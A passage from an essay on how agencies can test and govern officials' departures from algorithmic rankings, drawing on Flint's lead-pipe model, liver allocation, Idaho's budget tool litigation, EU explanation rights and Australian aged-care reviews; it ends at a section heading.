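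The obvious counterargument comes from the Allegheny study, in which De-Arteaga and her co-authors concluded that officials need the freedom to contradict a model because technical faults are always possible. Green mentions their findings but gives more weight to the many studies with contrary findings. Yet the fault in Allegheny County lay in the live database queries, so a review of the model on paper would probably have missed it, while the hotline workers were in a position to notice that something was wrong.

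Institutional review can also approve a model that later treats a group badly. The British liver scheme had been through simulations and expert committees, but its shortage of offers to cancer patients emerged only once it was in use. An official who can act now would also help someone like Nora, whose dementia the home care formula may undervalue, more than a promise to improve the formula next year.

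Green is most persuasive on the burden of proof. An agency that names human review as its safeguard is making a factual claim about its staff that it can test.

### Two offices with the same departure rate

Counting how often officials depart from the ranking is not enough to tell whether they catch its mistakes. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 cases a year and depart from the ranking in 20. In the first office, the ranking is wrong 25 times, and all 20 departures correct a mistake. In the second, it is wrong 120 times, and only 10 of the 20 departures correct a mistake. Both offices have a departure rate of 2%, but the first catches 80% of the errors and the second about 8%.

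A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that bail judges rejected 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one. Those judges were clearly not following the algorithm by default, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. In interviews published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, American judges and court officials described ignoring a risk tool altogether, and some did not know that their courtroom was supposed to use it.

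According to Green, some regulators' guidance treats infrequent disagreement with a model as a sign that an official's decisions are really automated. An agency that responded by setting a quota for disagreements would get more of them, but not necessarily better ones.

Researchers can make a similar mistake by dividing by the wrong total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help and harmfully adopted a wrong output in 12 of them, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those assessments. If all 12 harmful adoptions were among those 120, as the measure's definition implies, the pathologists followed about 10% of the wrong outputs.

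### Tests an agency can run

A better test records what officials think before they see the output, as Chanda and colleagues did. Joan's manager could hardly rank 130 people from scratch, but he could read pairs of files, one from each side of the cut-off, with the scores hidden, and write down who should come first. He would then see the ranks and could change his answers. Clinicians who had seen neither his answers nor the ranks would judge the same pairs, and their judgments would be used to check both.

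From the results, the authority should calculate how often the official switched on pairs that he got wrong and the ranking got right, and how often he held firm on pairs that he got right and the ranking got wrong. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Someone who follows the ranking by default would score close to 100% on the first and close to zero on the second. The physicians in the skin disease study scored about 64% and 65%. Writing down an answer may make people more inclined to defend it, so the authority should also watch a sample of the official's ordinary decisions.

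Officials may still benefit from the model's advice if they give their own view first. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

Time per case is easier to collect, but it can only rule out careful review, not confirm it. If the manager approves 40 names in 90 seconds, just over two seconds each, he cannot have read the files, but he may not have read them even if he takes all afternoon. A log of which files he opened would help. More time also does not guarantee better judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, though time pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

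The most direct measure is how often officials depart from the ranking when it is known to be wrong. An agency can sometimes find such cases in its own records. Joan's authority, for example, could compare the "lives alone" field with the register of deaths after each quarter. If nine applicants had an out-of-date entry and the manager corrected none of them, the authority would learn more from that than from years of departure statistics.

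It can also plant errors, as the GPT-4o trial did, but only in practice files, since a planted error in the live queue could make a patient lose a place. It needs a fair number of them, because if officials catch 14 of 20 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 46% to 88%. The practice files should also include plenty of correct outputs, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error.

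Used together, the tests can help distinguish the reasons for following.

| Why the official follows | What the tests would probably show |
|---|---|
| The ranking is usually right | Agrees with it even when the scores are hidden, and still catches planted errors |
| Checking takes too long | Catches errors visible on the screen, but misses those that require opening a file |
| Attention lapses | Misses errors on the screen as well, especially late in a long list |
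| Departing is risky | Points out errors in an anonymous exercise, but lets similar ones stand in signed decisions |

The agency should break down the results by group to look for selective adherence. Suppose officials correct eight of ten errors that lower the rank of applicants with Dutch surnames, but only four of ten that lower the rank of applicants with Moroccan surnames. A manager who saw only the combined rate of 60% might find it acceptable.

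## Writing rules for departing from the ranked order

Planted errors and hidden scores can show whether Joan's manager notices a wrong rank. If he does, he needs a lawful way to act on it, and the people he passes over need protection in case he is doing someone a favour.

The manager departs from the ranked order only when he gives a place to someone whose correct score is too low to earn one. If he corrects Joan's household field and sorts the list again, she moves up because the authority now has her facts right, and he has still followed the order. He also follows it when someone turns down a place and he gives it to the next person on the list.

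### How Flint ranked its homes

Flint, Michigan, departed from a ranking across the whole city. In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River without proper corrosion control, and lead leached from the service lines that connect homes to the water main. In March 2016 the city began replacing lead and galvanised steel lines, but it did not know where they were. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's old records with what inspectors found. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines, only three-quarters had copper along the whole line.

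The researchers, mostly from the University of Michigan, built a machine-learning model to rank the homes.

1. The model takes in each home's age, value and location, along with city records, water tests and the results of earlier digs.
2. A method called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, estimates the chance that each half of the line is hazardous.
3. A statistical layer adjusts the estimates by neighbourhood. Where crews have dug few holes, it pulls the estimate towards the city average.
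4. For replacements, the model puts the homes with the highest chance first. For cheap inspections, it picks homes partly at random and favours those it is unsure about.
5. Crews enter what they find, and the researchers update the model.

The inspections in step 4 used a hydrovac, a truck that exposes a pipe with a water jet and a vacuum hose. Each inspection cost as little as $250, while a full excavation that found only copper cost about $2,500. The random element was necessary because the first crews had dug where they expected lead, and found it at 165 of 171 homes. Based partly on those digs, the team estimated in 2016 that the city needed at least 20,600 replacements, which was far too high.

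The model classified 91.6% of 1,606 test homes correctly. But Abernethy and colleagues concede that it influenced where crews replaced pipes less than where they inspected, because replacements were harder politically and logistically. The early results therefore reflect the programme managers' judgement as well as the model.

### Digs per pipe, with and without the model

At the end of 2017 the city hired AECOM, an engineering firm, to run the programme, and AECOM stopped using the model's predictions. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of an Atlantic article, gives the totals for both periods.

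| Period | Homes checked | Lines replaced | Success rate | Digs per line replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to December 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% | 1.4 |
| January to mid-December 2018 | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | 6.7 |

Running totals in The Flint Courier News' *Flint Water Crisis Headlines* show that the first row goes back to the start of the programme and doesn't cover 2017 alone.

*Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) puts the cost of replacing a line at $5,000 and the cost of a fruitless excavation at $3,000. At those prices, each line replaced cost about $6,300 in the first period and $22,200 in the second. The second figure is too high because crews did some of the 2018 checks by hydrovac.

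### Had the easy pipes already gone?

The success rate would have fallen in 2018 whatever the city did, because crews had already removed more than 6,000 hazardous lines. The final counts allow an estimate of the drop. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* reports that crews eventually checked about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lines, and disconnected 1,380 lines where the owner refused access or could not be found.

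Subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves about 23,100 addresses, where crews later replaced 5,370 lines. The 10,531 checks made in 2018 can then be compared with two alternatives.

| How crews might have chosen homes in 2018 | Success rate | Digs per line |
|---|---|---|
| In perfect order, finding every remaining line | 51% | 2.0 |
| At random | 23% | 4.3 |
| As they actually did | 15% | 6.7 |

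No model could have kept the rate at 71% over that many digs, so the fall from 71% to 15% exaggerates the harm done by dropping this model. But the crews appear to have done worse than if they had chosen addresses at random. If all the disconnected lines were hazardous, the rate for a perfect model rises to 64% and the rate for random digging to 29%. These estimates are rough because the final count includes addresses that joined the programme later, and hydrovac crews missed some lead in 2018.

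Results from two wards support this. From January to August 2018, crews found hazardous lines in 156 of 163 excavations in the Fifth Ward, an old part of the city, and in 46 of 1,220 in the Second Ward. Plenty of lead remained, but crews did most of their digging elsewhere.

Webb and his co-authors report the same pattern by voting precinct. Crews made 1,565 excavations in the five precincts where they dug most, and 74 in the five where the model predicted the most lead. The model's percentages were often too high in the low-risk precincts; in one, it predicted 23% and crews found 5%. These errors matter little for choosing where to dig first, as long as the order is right. The researchers have an interest in this result because they later founded a company, whose work the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* promotes. The estimate from the city's own totals does not depend on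 their model.

### Why the city left the list

A bad handover is part of the explanation. AECOM was due to start in October 2017 but did not have a signed contract until 28 December, by which time the previous team had left. Its programme manager, Alan Wong, said he had received only a "heat map" of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his team had offered a probability for every address and that Wong had not answered five of his emails. Wong later swore in a court declaration that he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict what buried pipes were made of. Bridge Michigan noticed that an appendix to the declaration included a map based on the researchers' predictions.

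The mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted work done in every ward, and Wong said the administration did not want to explain to a council member why a district had none. Residents complained that crews had done a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. In mid-2018, after hydrovac crews had missed some lead, Weaver ordered full excavations instead. The programme then aimed to dig up the line at every active water account, because Wong and others thought residents would not trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe.

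These were serious concerns in a city where officials had dismissed complaints about the water. They are good reasons to check every home eventually, but they do not justify seven times as many excavations in the Second Ward as in the Fifth. Waiting a year for confirmation does little harm to someone with a copper pipe, but someone with a lead pipe may drink from it for another year.

The city could have met the political demand while delaying far fewer households. Suppose it had 1,000 digs, with a success rate of 80% in the most likely areas and 4% elsewhere. If it used all of them in the most likely areas, it would find 800 lines. If it reserved 100 for the other wards, it would find 724, so 76 households would wait longer in return for visible work across the city. The British liver scheme similarly reserves a share of its offers for certain patients. A council could vote on a written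 quota and defend it. In Flint, a lawyer for the plaintiffs who had sued over the water said the city could not explain how it was choosing where to dig.

The model also ranked pipes by the chance of lead and did not factor in who drank the water, which would have justified individual departures. For the first replacements in 2016, officials had looked for pregnant women and young children. A rule could have let the programme manager move a home with a baby up the list, with a note of the reason.

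### The court order of 2019

The state, which was paying for the work, said it would suspend payments because of how the city was managing the work. The plaintiffs, including the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the city was breaking their 2017 settlement. In early 2019 the parties agreed that the city would return to the model. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* describes a priority list of up to 5,200 addresses, which the city had to finish before digging anywhere else, "subject to limited exceptions". The city also had to report its progress and spending monthly. The court adopted the terms on 26 March in its *Order Amending Settlement Agreement* (2019).

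Webb and colleagues report that success rates in 2019 nearly returned to their earlier level, but the court's figures suggest a lower rate. By October 2020 crews had excavated at 26,106 homes and replaced 9,736 lines, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). That is about 6,700 more homes and 1,900 more lines than in mid-December 2018, or 3.5 digs for each additional line replaced. Both accounts can be true because the court's figures include homes that were not on the priority list, where crews expected to find less lead.

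The 2020 order dealt with a different kind of departure, in which the city wanted to skip all but six of about 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, arguing that they were too new to have lead pipes. Its evidence was poor. The plans showed what contractors had intended to install, and a spreadsheet listed some pipes as "assumed" and others with a question mark. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the homes, and crews had found three hazardous lines when they dug at eight addresses there.

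Judge David Lawson ordered the city to dig, holding that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority" and did not excuse the city from work it had promised to do. Any agency that ranks people for something they will all eventually receive should state in its rules that rank affects only when they receive it, because a low rank can easily become a refusal that nobody openly decided on.

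The programme had problems besides the order of digging. The settlement originally required the city to finish by March 2020. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* recounts that the city missed that deadline and several later ones, and that the court held it in contempt in March 2024. The state took over the remaining work. Crews replaced the last lines covered by the settlement in July 2025, and then about 500 others they had found during the work, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026). In August 2026 the city announced that it had no active lead service lines left.

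### When the first in line cannot proceed

Sometimes an agency has to pass over the top-ranked option even though nobody doubts its rank. Suppose a state fund has $20 million to lend to towns for safer drinking water and scores four projects by the health risk each would address.

| Town | Points | Loan requested | Ready to start this year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 92 | $9 million | No, engineering plans unfinished |
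| Birch | 85 | $8 million | Yes |
| Cedar | 81 | $7 million | Yes |
| Dunmore | 74 | $4 million | Yes |

If the fund holds $9 million for Alder, it can still lend to Birch, but the remaining $3 million is too little for either of the other two towns. If it bypasses Alder, it can lend $19 million to the other three towns this year.

The fund should list the acceptable grounds for a bypass before anyone applies, such as unfinished plans or no legal power to borrow. Staff should write to Alder with their evidence and give the town 30 days to answer. The money should then go to the next ready town in ranked order, because staff who could choose any ready town could use Alder's delay to help a favourite. Alder should keep its 92 points for the following year.

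Even a well-run bypass can be unfair, because a rich town can pay engineers to prepare plans in advance, while a poor one may need the loan before it can hire any. If the fund bypasses the same town twice, it should have to consider paying for that town's plans.

### Liver offers against the clock

A lender can give a town 30 days to answer, but a donor liver must be used much sooner. In the US, a computer ranks the patients each time a liver becomes available. Transplant staff call this a "match run". A fixed rule sorts patients into classes by factors such as medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. Wood, Paquin and Tilley (2023), in *A Revealed Preference Analysis to Develop a Composite Score*, studied 12,171 match runs from 2021 and early 2022 for one large group of adult donors. The average run ranked about 4,550 patients.

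Suppose staff offer a liver to one patient at a time, and each surgeon takes 45 minutes to decline. After 12 refusals, nine hours have passed, and a coordinator who fears losing the liver calls a hospital that often accepts difficult organs. Its surgeon takes the liver for the patient ranked 340th. This is an out-of-sequence placement, because the 327 patients ranked 13th through 339th never received an offer.

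The record has to distinguish refusals from skipped patients. A refusal code is a standard reason for declining an offer, such as the donor's age or the patient being too ill for surgery. Each of the 12 surgeons can give one. If the coordinator also enters refusal codes for the 327 patients nobody asked about, it will look as though staff followed the order.

The liver could become unusable while a coordinator waits for a second signature, so the rule has to specify more in advance. It could let a coordinator skip ahead only after a set number of hours or refusals, and then only to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital has already said it would accept that kind of liver. Without the second condition, patients at hospitals that answer the phone quickly would have an advantage over everyone else. A reviewer from outside the coordinator's organisation should examine the placement within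 a few days. The review would come too late for the patients who were passed over, but a coordinator who expects it has a reason to follow the rule.

Staff may also want to depart from the ranked order because the rule itself ranks people badly. Wood and colleagues explain that the American system could place a very urgent patient in a lower class behind everyone in a higher class, which is one reason the organisation running it was working on a points system. If coordinators kept moving such patients up the list, the people who write the policy would need to know how often.

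A departure record has to identify the version of the ranking that was in force, because a change of formula can also alter who counts as out of sequence. Wood and colleagues built a points score to imitate the existing ranking. For the same group of donors, its typical rank correlation with the real order in 2021 was 0.74 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, that means the two lists put about 87% of pairs of patients in the same order and reversed the other 13%.

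### Who may depart, and who checks

The Flint column below describes the arrangements after March 2019. The other two columns set out the rules suggested above.

| | Flint's priority list | The invented loan fund | Liver offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may depart | The city, within limited exceptions | Fund staff | The coordinator on duty |
| On what grounds | Those in the court order | A published list, such as unfinished plans | Time or refusals beyond a set limit |
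| Who countersigns | The judge, for any change to the order | A senior official outside the lending team | An outside reviewer, afterwards |
| What staff record | Monthly progress and spending | Evidence, the town's answer and the next town funded | The time, each refusal and every name skipped |
| What the public sees | A map of known or likely pipe materials | Each bypass, with its reason | Totals by hospital and by reason |

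The map came from NRDC and the researchers, not the city. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* explains that residents could click on their home to see whether crews had inspected it and, if not, what its pipe was likely made of. If Flint had published such a map in 2018, a family with a probable lead pipe could have asked why crews were digging on a street where the model predicted copper.

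### Should officials also explain why they followed the ranking?

Most departure rules require officials to give a reason only when they disagree with the ranking, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring a reason either way removes that advantage. It also gives a tribunal a reason to examine when an official has approved the ranking, which officials do far more often than they change it.

The main objection to requiring written reasons is the time they take. Suppose Joan's manager needs 45 minutes to read a file and five to write a reason. Doing this for all 40 places would take him more than 33 hours each quarter. If he skipped the reading, he would probably write "agree with rank" 40 times, and the authority would learn nothing from the paperwork it had paid for.

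A quicker rule would cover the ten files closest to the cut-off, where a different judgement is most likely to change who gets a place, and five others that the computer picks at random. That would take twelve and a half hours. For each file, the manager would have to state one relevant fact that the points table does not use and say why it did or did not change his mind. He could still invent a reason, but he would have to open the file to find the fact.

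A written reason for each weekly work list would be enough for Flint's excavations. Writing ten thousand separate explanations at five minutes each would take more than 830 hours, and most would be identical. Where the ranking is legally binding, as it is for Nora's home care, a written reason for following it would falsely suggest that there was a choice.

### A departure record for one applicant

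In a later quarter, Joan's authority has 126 applicants for its 40 places. Samir Haddad, an invented applicant aged 58, comes 43rd. The manager thinks Haddad should have a place and can offer him one under the statute.

| Entry | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Ranking used | Points table version 3, run on 4 May at 9.10 a.m. |
| Output | Mr Haddad: 55 points, 43rd. No place. |
| Facts checked | All fields match the ward file of 2 May. This is not a data error. |
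| Decision | Offer Mr Haddad the fortieth place. |
| Ground | Code B: a need that the points table does not measure. |
| Reason | He is blind. The table scores walking in a clear corridor, where he does fairly well. He has fallen twice on the ward, and his therapist reported on 1 May that he cannot yet move safely around his home. |
| People passed over | The applicants ranked 40th, 41st and 42nd, with 57, 56 and 56 points. I read their files. None has had a fall since the stroke. The person ranked 40th loses a place because of this decision. |
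| Evidence against | Mr Haddad has his wife at home. The person ranked 40th lives alone. |
| Contacts and interests | His consultant telephoned me on 3 May to ask for a place. I do not know the family. |
| Second signature | Dr Lena Ortiz, who works at another hospital and does not report to me, read all four files and agreed on 6 May. |
| Time taken | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Follow-up | The clinical panel will decide by 1 July whether to add sight loss to the table. |

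The entry about the people passed over will probably take the longest to write, and a manager in a hurry will want to leave it out, but it is the best protection against favouritism. Almost any applicant's story sounds persuasive on its own, so Dr Ortiz can judge Mr Haddad's claim only by comparing it with the other three. The consultant's call may have been proper, but an auditor should be able to see if the same consultant's patients keep moving up the list.

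The code lets the authority count departures by type over a year. The authority should check how often staff use a catch-all code such as "other". If they use it for 12 of 20 departures, either the list of grounds is missing something common or staff would rather not give their reasons. The authority should publish the number of departures under each code and how many ranks people moved, but not the individual records, since neighbours might easily recognise a blind man of 58 who has had a stroke.

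The follow-up entry includes a deadline for the panel. If the panel adds sight loss to the table, the next blind applicant will get the points without needing a sympathetic manager or a phone call from a consultant.

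## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

Mr Haddad got his place because the manager happened to read his file. Most people ranked too low have to find the mistake themselves. To do that, they need notice of the decision, reasons for it, and access to the facts and rules behind the output. If something looks wrong, they can ask the agency for an internal review, then take the case to an outside tribunal for merits review, and finally to court.

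In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities have fought the state over nearly all of these steps since 2012 in a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

### How Idaho calculated a budget

The Idaho programme pays for home care for people who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Around 3,600 people took part, each with an annual spending limit. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how the state set those limits.

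1. An assessor working for a contractor visits the person and talks to a guardian or relative.
2. The assessor ticks boxes on a six-page form. For using the toilet, for example, the choices run from "independent" to "total support".
3. Software turns the answers into money. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. Other answers moved the total further.
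4. The software puts the total into a notice, which the state sends to the person.
5. The person proposes services that cost no more than the budget, and a state care manager approves or refuses the plan.

Staff began building the tool, a statistical score, with 3,512 records, but errors and missing data left only 733 that the software could use. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people.

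### Reasons that a person can answer

When Idaho cut participants' budgets in July 2011, its notices did not explain the cuts. The courts held that participants needed enough detail to prepare a response, and by March 2016 the trial judge had rejected three versions of the notice. The third was nearly adequate, but it had a single box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. An assessor who had relied on a relative's remark could tick that box and write nothing more, so the participant would not know what to dispute. The judge suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with space for the assessor to explain how she had verified the change.

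Plain language matters as much as detail. In 2021 the parties argued over one sentence in another notice to the participants. The participants' lawyers said their clients read at a fifth-grade level (about age ten). The state's wording was more precise but raised the sentence to an eleventh-grade level. The judge chose the simpler version (*K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho).

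A European case about a €10-a-month phone contract led to a more general standard for explaining automated decisions. An Austrian mobile operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and according to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site, a detailed description of every step is not enough either.

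The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For a credit score with a fixed pass mark, that is fairly simple. In a queue the pass mark depends on everyone else who applied, so the agency has to report the applicant's score and the cut-off together. Joan's letter, which mentioned only "high demand", could have read:

"You scored 51 points. The last person to get a place scored 58. We gave you 24 points out of 40 for trouble walking, 18 out of 30 for trouble washing and dressing, and 9 out of 15 for expected benefit. We gave you none of the 15 points for living alone, because your hospital record lists you as living with your husband. If you live alone, you should have had a place. Priya Nair can change this decision if you call her by 14 June."

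The letter could also help Joan avoid a pointless dispute over her mark for expected benefit alone. Even full marks there would have raised her score only to 57, which was too low for a place.

The EU ruling concerns automated decisions. It interprets a right in data-protection law, which is separate from the right to explanation in the EU's AI Act. An authority might reply that its manager makes the decision himself, but that would be hard to argue if he approves 40 names by pressing one button.

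### Access to the record and the rules

Idaho's assessors took some of their scores from a copyrighted test booklet of about 20 pages. They copied scores by hand from many pages onto three worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and the state refused to let anyone use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher said copying would cost it money and let people learn the answers in advance.

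The judge found that this breached due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because nobody could prove a scoring error without the scores. He thought a court order restricting further use of the scoring pages would protect the publisher well enough. The EU court similarly ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

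Idaho repeated this mistake with the replacement tool. In 2021 the participants' lawyers asked for its user's manual, and the publisher, a professional association, refused. The state argued that its budget notice already contained everything an appeal required, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). The state lost, and the association stopped working with the state. According to the same court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), a working group that included the participants' own lawyers had compared three tools before the state chose this one, and apparently no one in the group foresaw the problem. Twenty states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment, according to a press release by the ACLU of Idaho (2023), whose lawyers represent the participants.

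An agency should therefore buy a tool only if the contract lets applicants and reviewers see every question, score and weight used in a case.

An applicant in a queue may not be able to find an error that affected her ranking, even with complete access to her own file. Suppose the person ranked 41st in Joan's quarter had 57 points, and the person ranked 40th was wrongly recorded as living alone. His correct score would be 43. Because of the error, the 41st applicant missed out on a place, although her own file was correct. Privacy law would rightly stop her from reading his file, so the reviewer needs to be able to check the records on both sides of the cut-off for her.

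### Reviewers who can change only the answers

In Idaho, a participant who disagreed with the care manager's decision had 28 days to request a hearing. The hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not change the budget or approve a service. The 2016 order did not add those powers.

Two programme managers could raise a person's budget in an informal review, but only if the person needed more for "health and safety". Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so the managers used their own judgement, and they did not explain their refusals. The judge required a written standard, a list of the documents that would satisfy it, and reasons for each refusal. Even a reviewer who can change the result needs a standard that applicants can read beforehand.

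Many participants could not have appealed by themselves. A service coordinator testified that hearings usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of collecting documents, and that almost none of her clients could have filled in the request. Of the participants, 859 had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. An official was asked how the state made sure that people without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal, and answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

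The judge held that the department must get a commitment from a competent helper before confirming a reduction. The state now trains and pays support workers to serve as these helpers, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

Nora would also have difficulty getting her funding level changed on internal review in Australia. If the aged care rules bind the delegate to the algorithm's funding level, they presumably bind an internal reviewer too. A reviewer could correct a misheard answer and run the algorithm again, but Nora's answers are accurate, so the review would uphold the same level.

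A lot of money can depend on that check. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* estimates that neighbouring funding levels differ by roughly $5,300 to $20,000 a year. It adds that people who appeal often do not know the reasoning behind their score.

### What Australia's review figures measure

The first widely reported count of reviews came from a Senate hearing in 2026. Since 1 November 2025, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review of decisions by assessment organisations. Of the 181 reviews it had finalised, 24 (13%) led to a different decision. The count was not limited to disputes about funding levels, so it may include disputes about eligibility or how urgently someone needed help.

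By early June the count had grown to 989 requests, Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606. Of these, reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. The published figures don't give an outcome for the other 65.

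| Share of requests that led to a change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Of those a reviewer decided | 132 ÷ (92 + 132) | 59% |
| Of all reported outcomes | 132 ÷ 541 | 24% |
| Of all finalised requests | 132 ÷ 606 | 22% |

A critic of the tool could accurately quote the first figure, and a minister could accurately quote the last. The 59% is the most useful figure for an older person deciding whether to apply, if her request has legal standing and she does not withdraw it. The department should care more about the 215 withdrawals. Some of those people may have got what they wanted through a new assessment, while others may have died or given up. The department could find out by asking them or their families.

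None of these percentages is the tool's error rate. There were around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026 alone, and fewer than one review request for every 250. People who ask for a review probably have stronger grounds than those who don't, but many people with a wrong result will never ask. Reviewed cases can therefore be misleading: when Idaho still had people reconsider budgets, reviewers raised 62% of the ones they looked at, although the state thought the tool underfunded only 10% to 15% of participants.

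If reviewers must apply the same algorithm, the 92 affirmed decisions may also include cases like Nora's, where the level is wrong even though every answer is right. Some of the 132 changed decisions may have been correct when the assessor made them, but were changed because the person's health got worse before the review. The figures show that reviews often change the outcome for people who obtain a decision, but they cannot show how many people the algorithm misclassifies.

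### A clinician before every refusal

An agency can also have a person judge a case before refusing it, so that fewer people need to appeal. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began testing this in six states on 1 January 2026 under a programme called WISeR. Private firms use technology, including artificial intelligence, to check whether certain treatments, such as keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, meet Medicare's coverage rules. WISeR's rules for refusals are unusually detailed, although it does not rank patients.

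The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a firm's clinicians or clinical reviewers to examine a request and confirm that it fails the coverage rules before the firm refuses it on those grounds. Norwood's *New WISeR model puts CMS squarely in the preauthorization business* describes the reviewers as appropriately licensed clinicians. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail, and the patient gets a copy. The patient's doctor may resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. Firms should normally answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient.

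The rules leave gaps. Firms may dismiss incomplete or duplicate requests without medical review. To reach Medicare's formal appeals, the provider must first give the treatment and submit a claim that Medicare will deny, so somebody has to risk paying for it. Firms can also earn money on items they refuse, which makes their own clinicians a weak check on refusals. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes that the firms have reason to decide correctly the first time, and says it will cut payments or remove firms if it finds problems with their denials. Finding those problems will depend on CMS checking a sample of the refusals itself.

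Having a clinician sign every refusal would not be a good check in Joan's programme. Reading the files of all 90 unsuccessful applicants at 45 minutes each would take more than 67 hours, and would still not show whether any of them needed a place more than the 40 people ahead of them. WISeR's reviewers compare each patient with a coverage rule, and approving one patient does not take treatment from another. In Joan's programme, an undeserved approval takes a place from the next person in the queue, so a clinician would do better to read files from both sides of the cut-off.

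### Tribunals and courts

A tribunal conducting merits review works under the same law as the agency. If the statute makes a formula binding, the tribunal would normally have to apply it too, so Nora might win only if the tribunal found different facts or a legal flaw in the formula. Joan's tribunal would have more freedom, because the statute in her case says "may". It would still need the whole list to decide whether she should rank ahead of people who are not at the hearing.

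Courts reviewing legality can stop a tool altogether, as happened in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there decided how many hours of help a disabled person received with tasks such as washing and dressing. The state then switched to Resource Utilization Groups, a fixed rule that sorts people into groups by their assessment answers. Seven people sued in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, people who lost hours alleged an average cut of 43%. A judge temporarily stopped the state from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. It also held that the plaintiffs did not have to finish the agency's internal appeals first. This matters when a complaint is about the tool itself and an internal reviewer can only check one person's answers.

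On 14 May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the tool for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The judge did not decide whether the tool gave people the right number of hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that later that week a legislative council approved an emergency rule that would let the department keep using the tool. The judge again ordered the department to stop and later held it in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports.

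The state could not easily go back to letting nurses decide either. CMS wrote that it had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. If a court suddenly removes a tool, the agency still has to decide right away how many hours each person gets. The lawsuit's first order protected only the plaintiffs. Everyone else in the programme, which had about 8,800 people according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), waited another 15 months for the wider ruling.

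Idaho's participants won broader promises but waited longer. Their settlement, which the judge approved in January 2017, set a goal of replacing the budget tool within two years. The state missed a court deadline of June 2022, and in March 2025 the judge held it in contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements of this kind. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), published in January, said that the department had gone "back to square one".

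The interim protection has probably helped participants more than the promised tool. Early in the case, the judge restored the plaintiffs' services to their level before July 2011. Until a new tool is ready, the settlement lets participants keep their earlier budget if it is higher. The Arkansas Department of Human Services later proposed, in a rule notice, to continue benefits automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out.

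### When one person moves up

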